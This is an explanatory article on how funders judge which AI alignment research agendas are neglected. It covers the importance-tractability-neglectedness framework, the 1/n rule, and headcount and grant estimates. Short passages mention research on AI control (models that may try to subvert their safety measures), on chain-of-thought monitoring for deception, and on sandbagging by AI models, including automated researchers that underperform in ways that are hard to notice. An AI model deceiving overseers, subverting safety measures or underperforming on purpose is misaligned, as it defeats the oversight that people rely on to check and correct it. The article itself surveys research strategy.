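# Methods for judging which AI alignment problems are neglected

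## What it means for a research problem to be neglected

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want them to do. Some researchers try to read the internal computations of neural networks, others look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors, and others build mathematical theories of how an artificial agent would reason. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders and research strategists have to choose which lines of work to expand. Many of them look for neglected problems, meaning problems that receive little effort, because they expect an extra researcher or dollar to do more good there.

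A funder who can pay for one more researcher might have to choose between two alignment agendas, one with ten people working on it and the other with a hundred. A research agenda is a cluster of work with shared aims and methods, often spread over several organisations. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives the agenda's shared aim (solving concrete safety problems with lightweight tools for looking inside a model), an account of how success would make AI safer, the names of some researchers, and an estimate of their number in full-time equivalents.

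A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the amount of work one person does full-time in a year, so two academics who each give half their time to an agenda make one FTE. In the funder's example, "ten researchers" means ten FTEs. The count also depends on whose time is included. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, left out people who were still training for such work and engineers whose systems might serve safety research but had some other main purpose.

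A funder wants to know the marginal value of adding to a research agenda, which is the good that one more researcher or dollar would do given the effort already there. This can differ a lot from the agenda's average value. For example, a hundred researchers may have done very important work on an agenda and left little for one more to do.

### The three factors

Nobody can observe marginal value directly, so funders usually split it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. The split comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) described a search for causes with unusually little philanthropic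 funding relative to their importance and tractability. It defined a "cause" as a set of problems whose workers are likely to interact and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate, a definition that roughly fits an alignment agenda on a smaller scale.

EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopaedia entry, credits the formal version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who published it in late 2014 through the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then turned it into a scoring system, set out in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. In this version each factor is a ratio:

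- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort per extra researcher or dollar.

Multiplied together, they give

> (good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase) × (proportional increase ÷ extra researcher) = good done ÷ extra researcher

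"Share solved" appears once above and once below the line, and so does "proportional increase". Both cancel, and marginal value remains.

Some invented numbers illustrate the product. Suppose that fully solving either agenda's problem would do a million units of good, so that each 1% solved does 10,000, and that a 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem. Adding one researcher to ten increases effort by 10%, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10,000 units of good. Adding one researcher to a hundred increases effort by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 1,000 units of good.

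The equation is true by definition because the quantities in the middle cancel, so by itself it is no evidence that small agendas deserve more money. The case for funding them depends on a separate claim, that tractability stays roughly the same as an agenda grows. If a one per cent increase in effort solved ten times as much of the problem in the larger agenda, the funder would gain nothing by picking the smaller. The product also cannot be used for a problem with no researchers, because the first entrant is an infinite proportional increase.

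The importance and the headcount also have to describe the same problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that a mismatch will distort the result. If a funder credits the ten-person agenda with the entire value of safe AI but counts only the agenda's ten researchers, the agenda will look far more promising than it is, because the count leaves out everyone else working towards safe AI.

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem with ten full-time staff gets ten points, and one with a hundred gets eight. The organization is reasonably confident in a ranking only when total scores differ by four points or more, and regards a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. The funder's two agendas differ tenfold in size, a gap of only two points, so the choice between them is a close call if headcount is all that separates them.

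### Logarithmic returns and the 1/n rule

The missing piece is how progress depends on effort. Write n for the amount of effort an agenda has received and P(n) for the share of its problem solved. The standard assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of effort:

> P(n) = k ln n + constant

Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount of progress, k ln 2, whether effort goes from ten to twenty or from a hundred to two hundred. The gain from a small addition is the derivative of P, which is k/n. If solving the whole problem has value B, the marginal value of effort is Bk/n. The three factors are importance (B), tractability (k) and neglectedness (1/n).

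This is the 1/n rule. An entrant adds k/10 to the smaller agenda and k/100 to the larger, so the smaller gains ten times as much progress if k is equal. (A whole researcher is not an infinitely small addition. The exact gains are k ln(11/10) and k ln(101/100), and their ratio is about 9.6.)

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives the same expression in a different way. It models a single problem that might turn out to be easy or extremely hard, and calculates how one more dollar changes the chance of a solution. The result is kB/z, where z is the total invested so far. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence for it.

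His z is a running total, though, while the funder has a current headcount, and the two can rank agendas differently. Ten people who have worked on an agenda for twenty years have put in 200 researcher-years. An agenda that grew quickly to a hundred people last year may have received only 150, so it has had less work despite having ten times the staff. Present headcount is a fair substitute for the total when both agendas have grown at about the same rate, which is often not the case in new fields.

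To explain why returns would be logarithmic, Cotton-Barratt assumed a field of many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. He also assumed that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Suppose ten problems take about one researcher-year each, ten take about ten, and ten take about a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first batch takes 10 researcher-years, the next 100 and the last 1,000, and each batch yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about one batch's worth of benefit, so the total benefit grows logarithmically with effort.

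Researchers do not really know in advance which problems are easy, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which they spread their effort evenly over all the problems. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each five per cent harder than the last, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its starting value as total effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units. Logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth, so returns diminish a little more slowly under the even spread, but the curve has nearly the same shape.

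The historical evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive but rather thin. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites as its main precedent the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially. A logarithmic curve would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show it too, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason.

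Cotton-Barratt also expects the approximation to fail at the very beginning and the very end of a field. The early failure matters for alignment, where an entire agenda can consist of ten people. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a new researcher adds only about three times as much to a ten-person agenda as to a hundred-person one. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, so the factor of three is uncertain, as is the factor of ten that a logarithmic relation would give.

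### What "if k is equal" assumes

The 1/n rule compares the two agendas fairly only if a one per cent increase in effort would solve the same share of each problem. That assumption may not hold.

Cotton-Barratt proposed estimating k from the probability p that a problem will be solved by the time total effort grows from its current level, z, to some larger level, y. In his simplest model, k is p divided by ln(y/z). For nuclear fusion, he guessed a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far, which makes k about 0.11. If it took a thousand times as much, k would be about 0.07. This tenfold difference in difficulty lowers k by only about a third because k depends on the logarithm of effort. He therefore argued that tractability may matter less than the other two factors.

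That is reassuring about y but not about p, because k is proportional to p, not to its logarithm. If the funder gives the larger agenda a 50 per cent chance of ever working and the smaller one 5 per cent, the smaller agenda's k is ten times lower, which cancels its tenfold advantage. Alignment researchers disagree this much about p for particular agendas, so a funder's choice between them may depend mainly on p.

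The logarithmic model puts loose bounds on k. Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that doubling resources rarely solves a whole problem, and that most problems solvable in theory would have a better than 10 per cent chance of being solved by a thousandfold increase. These two limits are a factor of 100 apart. That range is narrower than the range of importance or neglectedness across the world's problems, where 80,000 Hours reports gaps of a thousandfold or more, but it is still ten times wider than the gap in headcount between the funder's two agendas.

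The size of an agenda may also be evidence about k, for instance when it is small because researchers tried the problem and gave up. For this reason, 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a problem's favour only when others neglect it for bad reasons.

### Four meanings of neglect

People use "neglected" for at least four different comparisons, so two funders can agree on every fact about a research agenda and still disagree about whether it is neglected.

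In the plainest sense, a research problem is neglected when few people work on it and it receives little money, in absolute terms. The 80,000 Hours scoring table uses this sense, which is the only one that belongs in the 1/n term.

People also call a problem neglected when it gets little effort relative to its importance. Open Philanthropy, in an older statement of its criteria, asked whether parts of a cause "receive little support relative to their importance". Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. Few people would call $800 million a small sum, but tuberculosis research gets less than a tenth as much funding per death as cancer research.

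In the notation above, this second comparison is B/n, which is already importance multiplied by neglectedness. The ratio is informative on its own, but a funder who uses it to score neglectedness and then multiplies by importance counts importance twice. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) introduces a paper by Emily Oehlsen, then one of its managing directors, that pairs the three factors with the principle of equalising marginal returns. Under this principle, a funder should shift money between causes until the last dollar does the same amount of good in each. If marginal value is Bk/n and k is the same for every problem, that happens when effort is proportional to importance, so a problem twenty times as important should have twenty times as many researchers.

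A third group judges neglect by progress. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who scored ten research areas for neglect in 2020, compared the technical progress each had made with the progress he thought it needed, and added that he was not measuring "buzz". By this measure, an area with many researchers can still be neglected. The measure requires an estimate of how much is enough, which a headcount doesn't provide. When Hilton estimated that 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), a reader asked whether the right number was 500 or 500,000. Stephen McAleese, who has made similar counts, later suggested a minimum of a few thousand FTEs, based on the resources comparable problems had needed. A large shortfall is a reason to want the problem solved, but it doesn't show that one more researcher would help much, since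 the shortfall may exist because the problem is hard.

In the last sense, an agenda is neglected if it will have received little effort by the time the work matters. Suppose an agenda starts from nothing and its results will matter in five years. By then it will have received 50 researcher-years if it stays at ten people, or 310 if it starts at ten and doubles every year. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher-year added today raises the final level of progress by about k/50 in the first case and k/310 in the second, a sixfold difference even though both have ten people this year. The calculation assumes that adding a researcher does not change what others do. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption and notes that it can fail, because early work may draw other people in, or other funders may see the gap filled and stay away. 80,000 Hours have no general method for handling future effort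 and suggest considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

Whether the funder's hundred-person agenda counts as neglected can depend on the comparison. In absolute terms it is not the neglected one, because it has ten times the staff of its rival. But if its problem is twenty times as important, it has half as many researchers relative to importance as the ten-person agenda, and is the more neglected. Measured by progress against need, it is badly neglected if its methods work on small models but fail on the large ones that people actually use, while the ten-person agenda has nearly finished what it set out to do. If AI companies cannot sell their next products without solving its problem, and will put two thousand engineers on it within three years, it will not be neglected by the time the work matters. In that case, a researcher hired today will mostly bring forward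 results that the companies would have paid for anyway.

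## Counting the researchers in each area

The 1/n rule requires an estimate of n, the effort an agenda already receives, which funders usually measure by the number of people working on it. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so anyone counting them has to read staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and papers, decide who belongs, and guess how much of each person's time goes into the work. They can list organisations and put each in a category, or list research agendas and estimate how many people work on each. The two methods give very different results for which areas are small.

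### Totals for the whole field

Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 FTEs were working directly on existential risk from AI. Hilton then raised the estimate to 400, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000, and judged that about three quarters of these people did technical research. He described the change as an improved estimate, so it does not represent growth in the field. He had spent three or four hours on the old figure and about two days on the new one.

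Hilton started from three estimates of the number of technical FTEs. He got 196 from AI Watch, a database of organisations and people in the field, and 267 from a list of organisations that Stephen McAleese had compiled in 2022. He got 580 by adapting a count by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic computer science. The geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product) is about 312. The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107, so the total is a little over 400. The highest technical estimate is about three times the lowest, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in how much university research each method counts. Hilton also estimated that around 800 people work in supporting roles, but his 90 per cent interval ran from 2 to 2,357, which makes the estimate of almost no use to a funder.

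Hilton thought that refining his estimate of the total would not change anyone's decision, because 300 and 400 are both tiny numbers for a problem of this importance. He was right for his purpose, because 80,000 Hours compares AI risk with other world problems, which differ in neglectedness by far more than that. A funder choosing between alignment agendas needs much more accurate counts. If one agenda's count is a third of the true number and the other's is three times the true number, two agendas of equal size will appear to differ ninefold.

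### Counting by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese) lists about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, assigns each one a category, and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work there. The estimates total about 600 FTEs. A second list, of organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, totals about 500 FTEs. McAleese's totals for 2022 were 300 technical FTEs and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy.

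For each technical organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess". He counted only teams that work on technical safety full-time, so he excluded staff who do some alignment work alongside other duties and researchers who work on the same problems without calling their work safety.

Readers who knew particular organisations soon corrected McAleese's figures. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, not the 10 he had listed. Another commenter said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table listed 30. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30 FTEs. His non-technical list had 25 FTEs for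 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a commenter from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Errors like these partly cancel out in a total of 600, but they may not in a small category. McAleese's table lists 29 FTEs in reinforcement learning safety (work on systems that learn from rewards), all in three university groups. Correcting the count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI alone raises the category to 37.

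Researchers are harder to count at the AI companies than at the universities. McAleese counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), argued that the companies employ strikingly few safety staff, but the count it relied on is far higher than McAleese's. The companies declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the version of the column that ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the search found 373 people working full-time on safety at these three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees.

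Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's number from half a year earlier. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai also used a much wider definition, which included people who keep AI tools secure, fellows on temporary contracts, and bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all replied that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety work is part of all its key teams. If so, no search of job titles will find that work.

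McAleese also fitted a growth curve, in which technical FTEs rise by 21 per cent a year, doubling in a little over three and a half years. He needed a headcount for every year since 2010 but had only the current one, so he assumed that each organisation had been its current size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. His estimate for the whole field in 2015 was about 50 people. A commenter who remembered the field at that time thought it had at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his estimate was too high.

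Inflated counts for the early years make growth look slower, so actual growth may well have been faster than 21 per cent. Organisations that closed before McAleese began counting may be missing, which would make growth look faster. A reader noticed that McAleese's 2016 figure had risen from under 50 in the 2022 count to over 100 in the new one. Part of the rise comes from dropping the 2022 assumption that each organisation grew in a straight line from one FTE, and the rest comes from organisations he had since added. The reader suggested that if newly found organisations explain the pattern, the true number today could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the published one, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

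Another commenter compared the 21 per cent growth rate with an estimate that research on making AI more capable was growing at 30 to 40 per cent a year. If both rates are right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on AI, even though their number keeps doubling. This matters much more to a funder who judges neglect against what the problem needs than to one who uses an absolute headcount in the 1/n term.

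### One organisation, one category

The total is the most reliable part of McAleese's table, and the breakdown by area is the least reliable. Adding up the corrected rows for organisations still active gives 190 FTEs in miscellaneous technical research, 122 in interpretability (research into how neural networks work internally), 100 in evaluations and 82 in the safety of large language models. Thirteen smaller categories have between 1 and 29 FTEs each.

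All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, and they make up a third of that category. But Anthropic has at least a dozen safety teams, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the annual survey cited earlier. One works on interpretability, and others work on evaluations, the character of Anthropic's models, and safeguards against misuse.

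The same rule puts all 50 technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations and all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous. Large organisations tend to work on many things, so the table leaves out their smaller areas of work, and the small categories include only the groups that specialise in them.

Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be trying to subvert its safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. McAleese's table lists 11 FTEs in this area, ten at Redwood Research and one at a small group called Luthien, which is about a tenth of the number it lists in interpretability. But Arb Research also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as working on control. If only five of Anthropic's 40 FTEs and five of the Institute's 50 work on it, the area has 21 FTEs, nearly twice the number in the table.

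The miscellaneous category makes the counts even harder to interpret. It contains nearly a third of all technical FTEs, more than any named area, and McAleese describes it as mostly empirical work on several topics at once, such as supervising capable systems and defending them against attacks. A funder cannot assume that this work is spread evenly across areas, or that none of it falls in the areas that look empty.

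McAleese did split some organisations between his two lists. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has 50 FTEs in the technical list and 25 in the other. Dividing each organisation's staff by research area as well would have removed much of the distortion, but it would have required guessing what individual teams work on, and some companies will not say how many safety staff they have.

### Counting by agenda

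Arb Research organizes its review by research agenda. It covers about 70 agendas, with roughly two hours spent on each, and most entries include an estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), usually as a range. One researcher can appear under several agendas, so the review doesn't have to place Anthropic's staff in a single category.

Hyperstition studies, one of the smallest agendas, has an estimated 1 to 10 full-time-equivalent researchers. A hyperstition is a story that helps make itself come true. People write about how AI systems behave, their writing becomes training data, and the systems trained on it may then behave as described. Researchers on this agenda measure the effect and try to use it, for example by adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data.

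Between 10 and 100 researchers work on chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these researchers check whether a person or another system can spot deception by reading it. At least 100 researchers work on safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that companies place around a finished model to block harmful use.

These ranges meet only at their ends, so the order of the three agendas is fairly clear. Most comparisons are harder. Arb Research estimates that control has 5 to 50 FTEs, which overlaps with the range of 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring, so either agenda could be the more neglected. Control could be anywhere from five times the size of monitoring (50 people against 10) to a twentieth of its size (5 against 100). Under the 1/n rule, with importance and tractability equal, an extra researcher on control could therefore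 be worth anywhere from a fifth to twenty times as much as one on monitoring.

Eleven agendas share the range 10 to 50, including removing dangerous knowledge from models, lie detectors for models, and tests for models that deliberately underperform. Ten more share the range 1 to 10. An agenda with one researcher and an agenda with ten look identical in this list, though they differ by as much as the funder's two agendas in the example above. The ranges are useful for little more than separating the very small agendas from the very large ones.

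In its *Methodology*, Arb Research explains how it collected papers, drew up categories and asked about 50 researchers to check the draft, but not how it estimated FTEs. Readers also can't tell whether a range such as "10 to 100" is a confidence interval, a disagreement between reviewers, or the difference between a strict and a generous definition of who counts. Several entries, including agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is) and debate (having AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge), have no figure, and someone sorting a spreadsheet could easily mistake the missing numbers for zeros.

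Comparing the two sources where their categories roughly match shows how much depends on the procedure:

| Area | McAleese, FTEs | Arb Research, FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934, the sum of 14 agendas that share people |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 20–70 |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | no figure |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 10–100 |
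| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1–5 |

McAleese counts 4 FTEs working on chain-of-thought monitoring, all at one small organisation, Geodesic. But Arb Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of the agenda. Someone who relied only on McAleese's count by organisation would wrongly conclude that none of these companies was working on the problem.

Iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by correcting its outputs during training, has the widest definition in the review. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on it "in some sense", because the teams that do the final training at most AI companies are involved. That is nearly as many people as in McAleese's estimate for the entire technical field. Much of these teams' work also makes a product pleasant to use, and there is no agreed rule for dividing their time between alignment and product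 work.

### Where one agenda ends

Interpretability is the largest named area in McAleese's table. Arb Research divides the same area into 14 agendas, some of them very small. The one that compares how humans and neural networks learn has 4 FTEs. Another, which matches a network's parts to the steps of a particular algorithm to test whether the network carries it out, has 10 to 30. A grant applicant could accurately describe this second agenda as neglected, with perhaps 20 researchers, and a sceptic could just as accurately call it part of the most crowded field in AI safety.

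Drawing a boundary does not by itself make a researcher more useful, and the three-factor formula agrees, provided the funder applies it consistently. Suppose an agenda has n researchers and its problem is worth B. Split it into m equal parts, each with n/m researchers and a problem worth B/m. The marginal value within one part is

> (B/m) × k ÷ (n/m) = Bk/n

which is what it was before the split. In the earlier example, the hundred-person agenda's problem was worth a million units and one more researcher added 1,000. Cut that agenda into ten equal pieces. Each now has ten researchers and a problem worth 100,000. One more researcher increases effort by 10 per cent, which solves 1 per cent of the smaller problem and again adds 1,000 units.

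The apparent opportunity comes from the mismatch that 80,000 Hours warns about. A funder who still credits a subtopic of ten researchers with the full million units gets 10,000, which is ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make with alignment agendas because people usually argue for each one by saying it might prevent a catastrophe, and that argument sounds as strong for a subtopic as for the whole field.

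However, merging can hide a real gap. Suppose the million-unit problem has two equally important halves, and 90 of the hundred researchers work on the first. One more researcher would add about 560 units in the first half and 5,000 in the second. The merged agenda's average of 1,000 hides this difference. A funder should therefore split an agenda when effort is uneven within it, and make a new estimate of each part's importance.

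The calculation also assumes that work on one part doesn't help the others. This is often false in interpretability, where many groups can use a method that one group develops for breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces. When results carry over, the number of researchers, n, for a small agenda should include some who work on neighbouring agendas. Karnofsky's definition of a cause, which depends partly on whether the people involved are likely to interact, is a reasonable test of which researchers to count together.

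Some researchers also work on more than one agenda. Arb Research names Jack Lindsey of Anthropic under five, from training a model's character to comparing a model before and after further training, and it is hard to say how to divide one FTE among them. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" both have an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs and the same ten example names. Merging the two agendas gives 30 to 60 FTEs if the groups are largely the same people, and 60 to 120 if they are separate. The ten names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and presumably spends little time on either agenda.

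The boundaries between agendas also move from year to year, so growth rates for individual agendas are hard to trust. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research replaced its top-level division between controlling and understanding models with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. It also organised agendas less around well-known researchers and more around types of solution, and kept splitting and merging entries while writing. Character training and the geometry of a model's internal representations are new sections in this edition, but researchers had worked on both before. Anyone comparing editions could mistake a new heading for a new field, or a merged entry for an abandoned one.

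### Research done by AI systems

Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up under 5 per cent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, with the note "Not counting the AIs". All the counts above also leave out AIs. But n in the 1/n rule stands for total effort, including work done by AIs, so a count of people is a good substitute only while people do nearly all the work.

Some alignment research already aims to have AI do work that would otherwise take people's time. Google DeepMind has engineers working on automated alignment research, and Arb Research groups several agendas under the heading "Make AI solve it", including AI systems that supervise other AI systems and tools that use one model to explain another. Other researchers have built agents that audit a model for hidden faults.

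AI labour can change the ranking of agendas only if it is spread unevenly. If every researcher ran agents that did as much useful work as four more people, every agenda's effort would be five times its headcount, and the ratios between agendas would stay the same. But if 10 people on one agenda each had that much help and 30 people on another had none, the first agenda would receive the equivalent of 50 researchers and the second 30, so the agenda with fewer people would receive more effort.

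AI agents probably add more research effort in some areas than in others. An agent can try many versions of an experiment if a program can score the results, as it often can when the task is to make a classifier block more attacks. AI agents are less obviously useful in agent foundations, where part of the difficulty is deciding which mathematical question is worth asking, and a person has to judge the answer. If so, agendas with quick automatic tests would be receiving more effort than their headcounts suggest, and the more philosophical ones would be more neglected by comparison. Access to computing power also matters, because a company can give its own researchers far more of it than a university group can buy.

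Counting AI labour would require a way to convert agents' work into an equivalent number of people, and there is no obvious one. Computing cost and hours of agent activity are both measurable, but a thousand failed runs can use as much of either as one good result. People also have to check the output, which takes time away from their other work. Agents may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, and research on this includes work on automated researchers that do it in ways that are hard to notice.

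The AI labour on a problem can also grow faster than the staff. A group that wants ten more researchers may need a year to hire them, so this year's headcount gives some indication of next year's effort. But a company with spare computing capacity could assign thousands of agents to a different alignment problem within days. An agenda with three researchers may therefore stop being neglected without any change in the headcount.

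## Counting the money spent on each area

A complete record of spending would capture effort that a headcount misses, because money pays for computing power and AI agents as well as researchers' time. Nobody has such a record, so to estimate how much money an alignment agenda receives, an analyst has to add up published grants and government announcements, guess what AI companies spend on their own teams, and decide which agenda each sum belongs to.

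### Building a total

Stephen McAleese, who made the count by organisation described above, also wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. He used public grant databases for the main charitable funders and counted only work on risks from advanced AI. When a fund supported several causes, he estimated the share that went to AI safety. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $6.67 million in 2023. McAleese assumed that about two thirds of its grants concerned AI safety, so he counted a little over $4 million.

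AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research. McAleese estimated it as

> safety team size × typical gross salary × 2

The factor of two covers payroll taxes, offices, computing and other costs. He based it on the tax returns of two non-profits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total spending was 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood Research's was 3.3 times. For OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture, he estimated spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

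The result depends heavily on team size. McAleese later counted 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At his assumed cost of $400,000 to $600,000 per person, they would cost about $45 million a year. Glass.ai's much wider count of 373 people, which also covers xAI, would give $150 million to $220 million.

Spending on computing is even harder to estimate. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI must spend far more on computing than Redwood does. Company accounts don't resolve this uncertainty. Arb Research cites spending of £1.3 billion for DeepMind in 2024, but notes that this leaves out most of the true total, including the computing for its Gemini models.

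### The latest totals

The funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The table compares these figures with three smaller sources of money, using totals from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the crowdfunding platform Manifund.

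| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | How the money is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B expected | by fund and by grant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M, 88 grants | $63M, 115 grants (main round) | by track and by grant |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M, 20 grants | $0.7M, 13 grants; closed in August | by grant |
| Alignment Project | over £15M at launch | £27M in total, 60 grants | by grantee |

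None of these totals is broken down by research agenda. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, joined him for the main 2026 round and is paying $29 million of the $63 million. The fund split that round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and Freedom was the largest at $31 million. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and data centre certification, so much of the fund's money may go to policy work.

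UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a pool of government, company and charitable money. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but gives no sum for any field. The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but a later notice on its page *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme unlikely this year. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that the £27 million will recur.

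Manifund's estimates for the thirteen funders it profiles add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money is counted in more than one row. The 2026 sum includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund extrapolated that figure from about $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not assign the money to an agenda.

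### Assigning grants to agendas

The most detailed breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants by agenda is now two years old, from when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy (OP). *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* covers its grants on risks from advanced AI, excluding those for policy, and sorts them into areas such as evaluations, interpretability and field-building. The analyst spent a few hours on the work, classified most grants by name alone, put unclear ones under "Multiple" or "Other", and warned that there were definitely errors.

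Grants for 2024 came to $28 million, and 68 per cent of that went to evaluations, which test what models can do. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, so although interpretability or control looks far more neglected than evaluations in these numbers, the split may reflect that year's call more than a lasting priority.

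There are at least three totals for what Coefficient Giving gave in 2024, and the largest is fourteen times the smallest. Coefficient Giving's own total is $168 million, the grant-by-grant analysis has $28 million, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* has about $12 million for "technical alignment and oversight". Leaving out evaluations reduces the $28 million to about $11 million for the full year, close to Transformer's figure, so the difference between those two is probably due to how they define the area. Coefficient Giving's total also includes security and field-building, and may include grants that were missing from its public database.

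*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of Arb Research's survey, tried to give a public funding figure for each agenda. It had exact sums for some small groups, but its entry for evaluations was "N/A. Tens of millions?" and its entry for interpretability was "N/A. Millions." The reviewers had hoped to show funders quickly what others had already paid for, but wrote that this "proves to be hard". *Methodology* records that in 2025 they stopped collating funding figures and only named the funders. They doubled the time they spent on each entry that year, so they probably didn't stop because of a general lack of effort.

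### Errors in the grant data

A large grant often covers several years, but an analyst who works from award dates will count all of it in the first. McAleese attributes some of the jumps in Open Philanthropy's annual totals to this, citing an $11 million grant in 2021 that was meant to last the Center for Human-Compatible AI five years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together that is more than $138 million if counted at once, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly. Redwood is a leading group in AI control, so funding for control could appear to rise sharply in 2026 and fall sharply in 2027 even if Redwood spends at a steady rate. Counting grants this way may also explain part of the reported fall in Open Philanthropy's grants after 2022.

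Funders also give money to other funders, so the same money can be counted twice. If Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the fund passed it to a researcher, the two databases together would show $200,000. About 40 per cent of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so McAleese subtracted these transfers. Some newer transfers are harder to trace. Sixteen organisations back the Alignment Project, but only OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is public. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, but an analyst can't subtract those contributions from their totals without knowing the amounts.

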